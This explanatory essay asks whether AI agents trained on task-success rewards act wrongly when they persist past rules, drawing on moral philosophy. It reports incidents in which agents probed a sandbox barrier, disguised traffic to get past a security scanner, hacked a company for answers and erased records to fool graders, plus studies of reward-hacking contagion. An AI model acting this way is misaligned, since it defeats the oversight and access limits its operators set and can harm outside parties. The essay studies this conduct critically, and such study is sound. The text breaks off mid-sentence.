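# Persistence and moral agency in AI agents trained for task success

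## How AI agents are trained, and what it means to call one a moral agent

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a large language model and software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal someone has given it. Companies use agents to write and repair programs, search the web, manage files and do office work. Developers train them largely by rewarding finished tasks. In 2026, several agents kept going past limits people had set for them. Whether that was a moral failing or some other kind depends partly on how the training works and partly on what it takes for a being to act rightly or wrongly.

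### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Early reinforcement learning trained these models to give one good answer at a time. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how developers now treat the model as a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, and place it in a loop of decisions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Software around the model combines the user's request and the standing instructions into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen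 hundreds of times before the model produces a final message for the user and the loop stops. Many models also write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before each action. This text may or may not reflect what drives the action.

Much of an agent's information about its limits is also text. The Codex prompt includes a passage on which folders the agent may change and when it should ask the user for permission. Codex puts a technical barrier around the commands it runs itself, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits, so a rule may be technically enforced or may exist only as text. Bolin also notes that the last message can be a question to the user. An agent can therefore always end its work by reporting that it is stuck.

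Suppose an employee asks an office agent to fetch a spreadsheet of the department's salaries. The agent's instructions tell it to use only the employee's own access and to ask if that access is not enough. It requests the file and gets an "access denied" error. The error goes into the prompt, and the model has to produce something next. It might try again, in case the fault was temporary. It might tell the employee that it can't open the folder and ask whom to approach. Or it might open the folder with a colleague's login that it came across in a document earlier.

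### Training by outcome

Which of these the agent does depends heavily on its training. In reinforcement learning a model tries tasks, and the training makes the behaviour that earned reward more likely. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, give the standard formal description. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which contains the task and everything it has done and observed so far. It draws an action $a_t$ from its policy, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the environment returns a new observation. The whole run is a trajectory $\tau$, and at the end a checking program gives it a score $R(\tau)$. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected score:

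$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[R(\tau)]$$

$R$ is an outcome reward if it depends only on whether the agent completed the task. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, the reward depends on whether the agent's final answer matches the known correct one. According to *ResT* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, most approaches give a single reward of this kind after a series of tool calls.

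Suppose a developer trains the office agent on tasks like the salary file, and the grader checks only whether the right spreadsheet reached the employee, scoring 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. One common method, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. Suppose that in six of eight attempts the agent reports that the folder is closed, and in the other two it uses the colleague's login and delivers the spreadsheet. The average score is 0.25, so the two runs with the login score 0.75 above average and the six honest reports score 0.25 below it. The update therefore makes the steps of the two successful runs more likely, including using the colleague's login, and makes reporting the closed folder less likely. The access rule was in the prompt for every run but had no effect on the score.

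Researchers call this reward hacking because the agent earns the reward in a way the designers did not intend. The task in the example is impossible because no permitted route leads to the file. The right response was safe stopping, which means ending the task and reporting the obstacle. But an outcome reward does not depend on whether the agent follows the rule. If all eight attempts had ended in a report, every score would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from comparing them. Training can strengthen the use of the login only if at least one attempt includes it. Developers can also score individual steps, although Zhu and colleagues point out that precise scores for steps are rarely available in realistic tasks.

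Their experiments compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after reinforcement learning on a programming task and on FrozenLake, a simple pathfinding game. When both versions were placed in the same situation, the trained model chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the programming cases and 42.8% of the game cases, so its individual steps were, if anything, slightly worse. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the model's turn, the trained model chose better in 67.3% of the programming cases and 65.7% of the game cases. Starting from such mistakes, it finished 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the games, compared with 22.9% and 38.6% for the untrained model.

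The training, then, mostly improved the model's recovery from setbacks. Neither task contained a rule that the model could gain by breaking, so the figures are not evidence of misconduct. But they suggest why a closed folder is a difficult case. The agent receives the refusal as one more error message, and training has strengthened its habit of finding a way to continue after errors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges the same tension in the company's own systems, where persistence helps long-running models solve hard problems but also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions.

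### Moral agents and moral patients

*Models of Agency in AI Ethics Education* (Peris and Scantamburlo, 2025) adopts the standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. This definition includes spam filters and thermostats. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree and lists seven capacities that make it up: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle, has a little agency. An office agent has much more, though a human still sets its final goal and leaves it to find the means. Chai and Railton place the ability to regulate oneself by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated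 agents, not among these seven.

A moral agent is a being whose acts can be morally right or wrong and who can be responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged. The philosopher Tom Regan developed this distinction in 1983. He held that it is fair to hold moral agents accountable because they can apply impartial moral principles to work out what to do, and can then freely act on the answer or fail to.

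An infant cannot do this. If a baby knocks a cup of hot tea over a visitor, the visitor gets burnt and the baby has done nothing wrong. An adult who throws the tea has. Yet an adult who hits the baby wrongs the baby. So the infant is a moral patient without being a moral agent, while the adult is both. (Regan kept the word "patient" for beings that are not also agents. Most writers use it more widely, so that ordinary adults count too.)

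The two definitions also allow the reverse, a being that can do wrong but cannot be wronged. A machine without feelings would be the obvious candidate, if it could be a moral agent at all. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have conscious experience, but add that nobody understands such experience well. Either way, what people may owe AI systems is a separate question from what those systems can be responsible for.

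Peris and Scantamburlo use a well-known scheme by the philosopher James Moor that includes positions between the thermostat and the adult. The lowest level contains systems whose actions merely have ethical effects. The second contains systems with ethical safeguards that their makers built in, and the third contains systems that can process ethical information and work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor reserves the highest level for "full" ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and of which humans are so far the only example. The office agent certainly belongs at least on the lowest level. How high it could rank depends on the conditions for moral agency, on which philosophers disagree.

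### Four judgements about one act

Suppose the office agent, now working in a real company, uses the colleague's login, and forty people's salaries reach an employee who had no right to see them. Someone will say the AI did something wrong. That sentence can express at least four different judgements.

It can mean that the system caused harm. Blame in this thin sense applies to anything with effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the examples of a hurricane that is to blame for a wrecked harbour and a cat that is to blame for a broken vase. The agent caused harm in this sense, since the salaries would have stayed private if it had not acted. We can establish this without deciding what sort of thing the agent is, but there must be actual damage. If the folder had been closed by mistake and had nothing private in it, the same act might have harmed nobody.

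A second judgement is that a human assistant who had read those instructions, found the folder closed and borrowed the login would have acted wrongly, even if no harm had followed. What the assistant knew matters here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy for it. A fair comparison therefore gives the human assistant the same information the agent had. Even then, the verdict is about the human. It gives a standard for how an office agent ought to behave, but applying it to the agent as a moral verdict requires a further argument that the agent is the right kind of being.

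Another judgement is that the system has a defect, which is a kind of grading. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared grading to judging one apple better than another at the supermarket. Someone writing a letter of recommendation can grade a young philosopher's prose as poor without blaming the philosopher for it. The grade depends on the standard used. The agent in the file example is defective as the assistant the company wanted, one that respects access rules, but it worked perfectly by the score it received in training. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, distinguishes a malfunction, in which some part fails, from a weakness in the design. No part of the office agent failed. Its weakness came from the training, and it is up to the people who wrote the grader to fix it.

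The fourth judgement is that the system deserves blame. For Smart, blame adds to the grading an implication that whoever acted was responsible. This judgement requires moral agency, which the other three do not establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the powers that make a being morally responsible differ from the power to cause things, and gives the example of a young child who causes some outcome. In the file example, the first three judgements hold by the company's standard for a defect, and the fourth is still open. Someone who rejects the fourth can still accept the other three, and the company can still withdraw the agent, retrain it and make amends to the forty employees.

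### Beliefs and goals as a way of predicting

It is hard to describe the office agent without saying that it "knew" the rule or "wanted" the file, and such words can seem to imply that it has a mind. Dennett's intentional stance offers a way to use them without settling whether it does. Dennett imagined playing chess against a computer and asked how a person might predict its moves. One could calculate them from the machine's physical state (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming that every part works as designed (the design stance). By 1971 the best chess computers had become too complicated for either method, even for their designers. The opponent does better to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals, constraints and information.

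Adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision. Dennett wrote in 1971 that calling something an intentional system does not mean that it really has beliefs and desires. He observed that people successfully treat chess computers as intentional systems, whatever the machines are made of and whether or not they are conscious or moral agents. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) defines an intentional system as one whose behavior can be predicted by this method, "whatever its innards".

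The stance is useful for predicting what the office agent will do. If we describe the agent as having the goal of obtaining the spreadsheet and knowing that the folder is closed and a login is at hand, we predict that it will use the login. If we add the access rule as a constraint, we predict that it will report to the employee instead. The difficulty is that the two descriptions predict the same behaviour whenever the folder opens normally, so those errands give no reason to prefer one over the other, however many we observe.

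Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the bolder claim that any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". With people, animals and computers, the method often yields predictions that no other practical method can. Dennett used this difference to answer the obvious objection that the method works for everything, even a lectern. One could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and predict correctly that it will not move. But the method adds no predictive power in that case, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do.

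By this later standard, a capable AI agent may well have beliefs. Dennett admitted that the position had persuaded few people, but even if it is right, having beliefs in this sense is not enough to make something a moral agent. The method also works on clams, which nobody holds morally responsible. A clam will not loosen its grip on a closed shell until it is "convinced" that the danger has passed.

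Predicting the office agent's behavior from its goals leaves two questions open. Does a system that seeks task success have everything it needs to be a moral agent? And is the agent's persistence, which kept it working after the folder turned out to be closed, a moral matter at all?

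## Persistence, skill and moral goodness

Persistence is the tendency to keep working towards a goal after obstacles and failed attempts. Calling a person persistent is usually a compliment. The office agent showed persistence by finding another way to the spreadsheet after the folder turned out to be closed. Whether that was a moral matter depends on what sort of quality persistence is and how it relates to being good.

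### What counts as persistence

Persistence requires an obstacle. A person who happily reads a very long novel has not persisted, however many weeks it took. In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) make this point about grit, their word for perseverance in difficult long-term goals. The goal also has to stay the same, though the means can change. A student who fails an exam, finds a tutor and sits it again has persisted, and so has one who revises the same way as before and sits it again. Because persistence is a tendency, a single determined afternoon is weak evidence of it.

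By this definition, the office agent could have persisted after the refusal either by using the colleague's login or by asking the employee who could grant access, since both would have continued the errand. Knowing that an agent is persistent is therefore not enough to predict which of these it will do.

Several other qualities look like persistence from the outside. Stubbornness is persistence that no longer responds to good reasons for giving up. Someone who sends out forty job applications and rewrites the letter after each rejection may work harder than a stubborn person without being stubborn. Obedience means doing what someone in authority says because they say it, so an obedient assistant stops when told to, while a persistent one might not. Ambition is about the size of the goal. A person can be dogged about crosswords and want nothing grander, or dream of a Nobel Prize and drop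 every project at the first setback.

Commitment to a value is the hardest of these to tell apart from persistence, because the two often lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a campaigner has spent ten years trying to get an old dam removed for the sake of the river. Nobody could tell from those years whether she cares about the river or is merely persistent about the plan. Then a survey shows that removing the dam would release poisoned mud and kill the fish. If she cares about the river, she drops the plan, whereas if she is merely persistent, she looks for a way round the survey.

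### Traits that serve any end

Immanuel Kant opened the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that only a good will is good without qualification. In the translation that Lumen Learning's *First Section* reprints, he says that qualities such as intelligence, courage, resolution and perseverance are good in many respects but can become "extremely bad and mischievous" if the will that uses them is not good.

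The argument has two premises. Whatever is good without qualification stays good no matter what accompanies it. Perseverance does not stay good when a bad will accompanies it, since a criminal who perseveres is more dangerous than one who gives up easily. So perseverance is good only on a condition, and the will has to supply the condition. This is weaker than the claim that perseverance is morally neutral. Kant could happily agree that good people need it too, and that a good person without it would get little done. (What makes a will good, which for Kant has to do with acting from duty, is a separate matter.)

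Aristotle had reached a similar conclusion in the *Nicomachean Ethics* by examining how people decide what to do. In Book VI, he describes cleverness as the ability to find and take the steps that lead to whatever goal we have set. It deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human life as a whole. It requires both cleverness and a correct view of what to aim at, and Aristotle thought that wickedness distorts this view. Someone who is not good can therefore be clever but not practically wise.

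Aristotle noted that a clever bad man gets what he set out to get and has in one sense deliberated correctly, though what he gets is a great evil. He added that someone who achieves the result they ought to, but through a false step in reasoning, has not deliberated well either. This second case is closer to the office agent, whose false step might be assuming that it may use any login that opens the folder.

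Aristotle also distinguished crafts from virtues by comparing deliberate and accidental mistakes. In a craft, someone who errs on purpose is better than someone who errs by accident. A pianist who plays a wrong note to show a pupil what it sounds like is no worse a pianist for it. The reverse is true of virtues, since a shopkeeper who deliberately gives too little change is worse than one who miscounts. Aristotle connected this with the difference between making and acting. Making has a product separate from the activity, so we can judge a carpenter by the table, whereas the aim of acting is to act well. An outcome reward depends only on whether the spreadsheet arrived, so it evaluates everything an agent does as making.

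Persistence is closer to the crafts on this test. A person who could easily carry on, but deliberately stops because the goal has turned out to be worthless, has not shown a lack of persistence. Yet persistence is not quite a skill. In a chapter called *Virtue*, the philosopher G. H. von Wright observed that each skill belongs to some activity, as a chess player's skill belongs to chess, but that there is no art of "couraging" at which brave people excel. There is no art of persisting either, because people persist at other activities, such as chess, climbing or burglary.

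Von Wright thought the Greek language had misled Aristotle into placing virtues too close to skills. Annas (2023) argues that the two are close because people acquire virtue in much the way they acquire a practical skill, but admits that the comparison does not carry over easily to vice. Even if Annas is right about what virtue is like and how people acquire it, having a skill is not enough to make someone morally good.

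Persistence fits better into a category that more recent philosophers have identified. Bernard Williams spoke of executive virtues, such as courage and self-control, which help people carry out their purposes without supplying those purposes. Robert Adams called them structural virtues and, as West (2016) explains in *Willpower and the Cultivation of Virtue*, contrasted them with motivational virtues. Generosity is a motivational virtue because it requires caring about other people's wellbeing. Courage, self-control, patience and perseverance require no such motive. They concern how well a person manages whatever motives he or she has, and Adams described their excellence as a matter of "personal psychic strength". West compares them to flying buttresses, which hold up a cathedral but could also support a den of thieves.

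If an agent cannot recognise what it ought to avoid, making it more persistent is likely to increase the damage it does. Aristotle remarked that children and animals have natural dispositions towards courage and other virtues, but that without reason these dispositions do harm, just as a strong body that moves without sight may stumble badly. Thomas Aquinas later used the example of a blind horse, which falls harder the faster it runs.

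### Courage in a bad cause

Adams still counted perseverance among the virtues, but it can seem odd to say that a burglar's virtues helped him burgle. Philippa Foot discussed this puzzle in *Virtues and Vices* (1978). Aquinas had held that virtues can produce only good actions, while many modern philosophers allow that a villain's virtues may help him do wrong. Foot's example was a murder committed for gain in the face of real danger. The murderer is not a coward, but most of us hesitate to call the murder a courageous act.

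Foot explained the hesitation by comparing virtues to poisons, in a passage that *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009) reproduces. We call something a poison or a solvent because of a power it has, but it does not always exercise that power. Arsenic is a poison, yet doctors treat one form of leukaemia with an arsenic compound, and we might say that it is not acting as a poison there. Virtues are named for their power to produce good actions and good desires. The murderer's courage is real, and courage is a virtue, but it does not operate as a virtue in the murder. This is why we can say that the murder "took courage" and still find it strange to call it an act of courage.

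As Voorhoeve summarises Foot's thinking, courage requires constancy in pursuing a good aim despite known threats or risks. Read strictly, this would mean that the murderer showed only something resembling courage, whereas the passage about poisons allows that the murderer had the trait.

Foot and Adams agree that the murder is wrong and that the murderer has a quality which other people use well. They disagree about whether the bad use is a departure from what the quality characteristically does. Chemists can find out what arsenic characteristically does to a body, but it is less clear how to find this out for courage or perseverance. Von Wright offered something like an answer when he compared virtues to sight and memory, which people need if their lives are to go well. But burglars need perseverance too, and the trait itself is no better suited to honest purposes than to theirs. West remarks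 that if courage does require a good end, that end must come from a motivational virtue. This seems to me true of perseverance too, whichever vocabulary one prefers.

Foot's defence is harder to extend to the office agent. People had reasons to value perseverance before anyone used it for burglary. The agent's persistence came from training that rewarded finished tasks, so its characteristic operation, if it has one, is finishing tasks, and good action would have to come from something other than its persistence.

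### How long to keep trying

A trait can be worth having without being morally good. Morton and Paul defend grit on practical grounds and expressly avoid treating it as a virtue or a moral achievement. They begin by doubting the usual view that people give up because their willpower runs out. A runner who repeatedly injures her hamstring, or a graduate student whose papers keep getting rejected by journals, often quits because she has concluded that she will fail. Her setbacks are painful, but they are also evidence about her chances of success, so grit must consist partly in how a person responds to that evidence.

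Persistence creates a puzzle about rationality. Suppose a student values a doctorate at 100 and a legal career, which she is sure she could have, at 45. If her chance of finishing the doctorate is 60%, its expected value is 60 and she stays. After two bad terms, an impartial observer puts the chance at 40%, so the doctorate's expected value falls to 40, below that of the legal career. If she switches whenever the alternative has the higher expected value, she will abandon nearly every project that goes badly for a while, as most difficult projects do. If she refuses to look at the evidence, she may waste years, and she will not learn what she needs to improve.

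Morton and Paul's solution concerns what they call an evidential threshold, the amount of evidence a person requires before changing a belief. Thresholds can reasonably vary with a person's needs, so someone who badly needs the bank to be open will want better evidence that it is than someone who is only passing. They can also vary because evidence about distant success is usually inconclusive, and rational people can differ over when it is strong enough. Within that range, a person who has committed to a goal does well to require more evidence than an onlooker would before concluding that she will fail. A student still choosing her subject might rule out English after one disastrous essay, but once she has settled on physics, a single bad exam should not be enough to make her think she cannot do it.

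The bad exam should still change how she studies, and she should keep track of further failures, because if enough of them accumulate, her confidence should fall sharply. At that point persistence can become self-deception. Morton and Paul describe an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, has never managed it, and now resolves to become a world-class middle-distance runner. The resolution raises the threshold only for new evidence, and the old evidence was already compelling by the higher standard. A person would also be deceiving herself if she raised the threshold again each time the evidence reached it.

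How much persistence is wise depends on a person's circumstances. A student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student can absorb the same failure. Morton and Paul suggest that people for whom failure would be devastating may do better to remain highly sensitive to bad signs, even after committing themselves. *There's Grit, and Then There's True Grit*, in The New Rambler, makes the related complaint that nobody can follow "never give up, except when it's the best course of action" as a rule. Morton and Paul say which considerations should move the threshold, but leave the person to weigh them rather than supplying a rule to follow.

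Their account covers only the belief that further effort will succeed, but a setback can be evidence about other things. An "access denied" message makes it less likely that the office agent will get the file, and also suggests that the agent isn't supposed to have it. The case for a high threshold is that it keeps the agent from despairing too early, but being slow to notice that someone has closed a folder on purpose has no comparable benefit. If a mistake would hurt other people, the agent has reason to want strong evidence of permission before going ahead. So an agent could have a perfectly rational degree of grit and still not know whether it may use the login.

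### Limits on means and costs to be weighed

Answering that question requires a different kind of consideration, a moral constraint. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* describes deontological theories, of which Kant's is the main example, as those that define right action primarily by constraints on how people pursue the good or their own purposes. Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he called these limits side constraints. A side constraint limits the means a person may use, however valuable the goal is.

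The alternative is to treat breaking the rule as a cost. Let $V(a)$ be the value of what an action $a$ achieves, $H(a)$ the harm or wrong it involves, and $w$ the weight that the agent gives to this harm. An agent that weighs costs chooses

$$\max_a \,[V(a) - wH(a)]$$

while an agent under a side constraint chooses

$$\max_{a \in P} V(a)$$

where $P$ is the set of permitted actions. Suppose that reporting the closed folder is worth 0, delivering the spreadsheet is worth 10, and using the login carries a weighted cost of 15. The weighing agent reports, because 10 minus 15 is less than 0. If the spreadsheet becomes urgent and delivering it is worth 20, the same agent uses the login. The constrained agent reports in both cases, since the login was never among its options. The two behave identically until the task becomes important enough.

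A very large $w$ is not quite the same as a side constraint. With an infinite weight, even a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the harm would outweigh any benefit, and the agent could hardly do anything. The agent might also have to break the rule once to stop others from breaking it more often. Nozick illustrated this second problem with a mob about to rampage through part of a town. Punishing a person known to be innocent might calm the mob and prevent many worse violations of people's rights. That would be the right choice if the goal were to minimise violations, but a side constraint forbids it because the constraint governs what the person deciding may do to someone.

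Nozick saw that this can look irrational, since if violations are so bad, it seems there should be as few as possible. His answer was that people are separate individuals with one life each, and that when one person is used for the benefit of others, their gain does not make up for that person's loss. Critics find this unconvincing when large numbers of people are at stake, and Nozick left open whether a constraint might be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Such an exception would bring back some weighing in extreme cases, but the distinction would survive in all others, because no ordinary benefit would justify violating the constraint.

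People sometimes impose similar limits on themselves for practical reasons. West mentions "bright lines", simple rules that a person resolves never to break, and reports that they make temptation much easier to resist. Without such a rule, a dieter has to find a reason to refuse each biscuit.

### A burglar, a climber and a doctor

A burglar who has practised opening locks for years, through many failures, is persistent and highly skilled. An apprentice locksmith could practise just as long and as patiently, and nobody would object. The burglar does wrong by entering people's homes to take their things. If he weighed his victims' losses against his own gain, he would leave poor houses alone but still rob a rich one when the haul was large enough. A side constraint against burglary would rule out both. His case fits Kant's and Aristotle's views well, because his goal is bad and his good qualities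 make him better at reaching it.

A climber near a summit passes an injured stranger whose life is at stake and keeps going, although she could help without much danger to herself. Her goal and every step she takes towards it are innocent, and she does not use the stranger as a means to anything. She breaks none of Nozick's side constraints, which forbid certain ways of treating people but do not in general require anyone to give aid. Yet most people would say that she acted badly. The idea of weighing explains this judgement better, because she either gave the stranger's life far too little weight against reaching the summit or never considered it. Acting well therefore requires noticing when something matters more than the goal, as well as respecting limits on means.

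The doctor who will not give up on a patient is the most instructive of the three, because the goal is good and the motive is kind, but whether the persistence is good still depends on the circumstances. If the patient wants to continue and the chance of recovery is small but real, the doctor's persistence is admirable, and Morton and Paul's account helps to explain why it can be rational. If several treatments have failed and the evidence is overwhelming that another would bring only pain, the doctor has become stubborn or is deceiving himself, and the patient suffers as a result.

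Suppose the treatment would probably work, but the patient understands this and still refuses. A doctor who weighs her refusal against the expected benefit will respect it when the benefit is modest and override it when the benefit is great. A doctor who regards her refusal as a side constraint will keep trying to persuade her, perhaps for weeks, but will not treat her without her consent. Both doctors are persistent, and both want her to live. The office agent is in a similar position, since fetching a spreadsheet is a legitimate task and only the use of the login is at issue.

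### The neutrality argument

These cases bear on an argument that might seem to clear a persistent AI agent of any moral failing:

1. Persistence is morally neutral, because it serves good and bad ends alike.
2. When the agent pressed on, it was exercising its persistence.
3. So in pressing on, the agent did not fail morally.

The first premise is open to dispute. Foot held that such traits are virtues, even if they do not always operate as virtues, and Kant thought perseverance good in many respects. But even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premise is about a trait and the conclusion is about an act. The argument would also need the premise that exercising a neutral trait is always neutral, which is false. Physical strength is a neutral trait, but a man who uses it to hold someone's head under water commits a serious wrong.

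Adams (2010) gives a general reason to expect this in *A theory of virtue*, which treats the evaluation of character and the evaluation of actions as separate parts of ethics. Each should take account of the other, but neither is systematically prior. If that is right, judging an agent's persistence does not settle how to judge its particular actions. West's example of the endurance artist David Blaine illustrates the difference between having a trait and exercising it. Blaine once spent sixty-three hours encased in ice, yet between stunts he has let his self-control go and gained fifty pounds in three months. He had the capacity for self-control throughout, but having it did not determine whether he used it or for what purpose.

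An act can be described in several ways. "It continued with the task" and "it opened the folder with someone else's login" can both be true of the same event, and the harmless description does not cancel the other. Saying that the agent did nothing except continue therefore does not rescue the argument.

Persistence can lead to a moral failing without a bad motive. The climber bore the injured stranger no ill will, but she failed morally by not letting the stranger's injury interrupt her. The doctor who treats a patient against the patient's will has an excellent motive and still wrongs the patient. These cases are counterexamples to a better version of the defence, which holds that a moral failing requires a bad motive and that persistence does not involve one.

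The reverse mistake is to conclude that an agent's persistence was a vice because it did something wrong while persisting, or that a less persistent agent would have been better. An agent that gave up at the first error message would never have used the login, but it would also have abandoned many tasks it had every right to finish.

The people in these counterexamples are all human adults, who can do wrong if anyone can. Because the neutrality argument fails, persistence would not excuse a being that can do wrong, but this does not show that the office agent is such a being.

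## What AI agents do when the rules stand between them and success

In July 2026, OpenAI described a real agent in much the same position as the imaginary office agent. The company had been testing an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions are to post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. A technical barrier blocked its access to the public internet, so it spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on posting publicly.

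According to OpenAI, the earlier models kept to the limit because they were less persistent than the new one and failed to find a weakness. They may have been trying to make the same public post, so where their results ended up doesn't show that they respected the limit.

This case is less clear than that of the salary file because the model had two conflicting instructions. A new employee might wonder whether the contest's rules or the employer's took priority. But the barrier was evidence that OpenAI did not want the model to post publicly, and that should have settled the matter. The model treated the barrier only as a problem to solve, when it could have asked instead. The consequences were also hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

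In another incident, the model had no second instruction to confuse it. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions to its problem, and it tried to obtain them even though they were private. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending. It explained in its comments to the user and in its chain of thought that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

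OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. Some violations late in a run may happen because the model has lost track of a rule, not because it is overriding it. This is unlikely to explain the scanner case, in which the model described the obstacle while working around it.

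### Tasks that no model had solved

A far more damaging incident took place earlier that month, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test that asks agents to find and exploit a security weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they improvised a message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages.

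In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The figures on impossible tasks are striking. In OpenAI's evaluations no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, about 22%, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. (Unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible, although ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of them might be.)

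OpenAI had also given the agents different amounts of reasoning to use, and the more an agent had, the more likely it was to join the message board. This is what one would expect if persistence leads to violations, but it does not show that an agent becomes more willing to break rules as it goes on. Suppose that at each step there is a small fixed chance $q$ that the agent does something forbidden. Over $n$ steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

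$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, this comes to about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. An agent whose inclinations never changed would still break more rules in longer runs.

OpenAI found that agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as they kept working, so the chance of an agent using one probably wasn't fixed. It might rise on an impossible task because an agent normally tries the obvious methods first, and most of those are permitted. Once they have all failed, only forbidden methods remain. An agent under a side constraint would then stop and report the obstacle, while a merely persistent one would try the forbidden methods. OpenAI says that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

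The agents had also learned some of this in training. In one task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original, though it could test its version against the hidden original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another task, a post on a practice social media site had to show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent took control of the system it was running on, changed the time there and again earned the reward.

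Nobody had designed the second task to be impossible. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. Each faulty task that remains can reward a violation, as the one with the closed salary folder did. OpenAI adds that developers sometimes want an intelligent agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

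OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training continued. Rewarding violations would produce this increase, but so might growing skill, because a more capable model notices more openings. The increase alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Some models also tried to erase or alter their own records so that the automatic grader would not notice they had cheated, and they wrote about these attempts openly in their chains of thought. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. If the chains of thought are a fair guide to what drove the behaviour, the agents did not think they were supposed to copy answers.

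It is hard to judge from the incident how much the message board contributed, because the agents most likely to use it were already in difficulty. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested the influence of other agents directly, in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

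When Vaid changed only the label on a cheat, most agents still copied it if it was marked as rejected, although the rate fell to 34% if it was marked as rejected by an AI reviewer. The effect also carried over to a new problem with no shared record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, these differences are good evidence that exposure causes cheating. The cheats in the experiments fooled an automatic check, which is a much milder offence than breaking into another company.

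OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving the model the software and standing instructions that Codex normally uses cut its tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of the earlier level. A model's conduct evidently depends on its setting. Its persistence might too, and it should be possible to vary that persistence and observe how well the model follows the rules.

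### Turning persistence up

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents three office tasks that could not be completed within their documented rules, though the agent could always stop safely. In the first, the agent had to bring a store of records back under its size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to delete would not free enough space, and the rest was under a legal hold. In the second, it was told to release a new version of some software that the release manager had not yet approved. In the third, it had to send a partner a list of customers, some of whom the company's privacy policy did not clear for sharing.

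The researchers made the agent more persistent by adding a line to its prompt telling it to see the task through. Whenever it tried to stop before reaching the goal, they sent a message telling it to keep going, up to six times. They tested three open-weights models, which anyone can download, and one commercial model from OpenAI. A program judged each run by its final state, for instance by checking whether protected records had been deleted, rather than by the agent's description of its work.

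Across the four models, violations rose from 29.2% to 58.3% of runs. All four moved in the same direction. The researchers then kept the persistence prompts and added a simulated user, who replied each time the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. This user was either silent, agreeable, trusting ("just handle it") or inclined to ask whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. Lee and colleagues report these violation rates:

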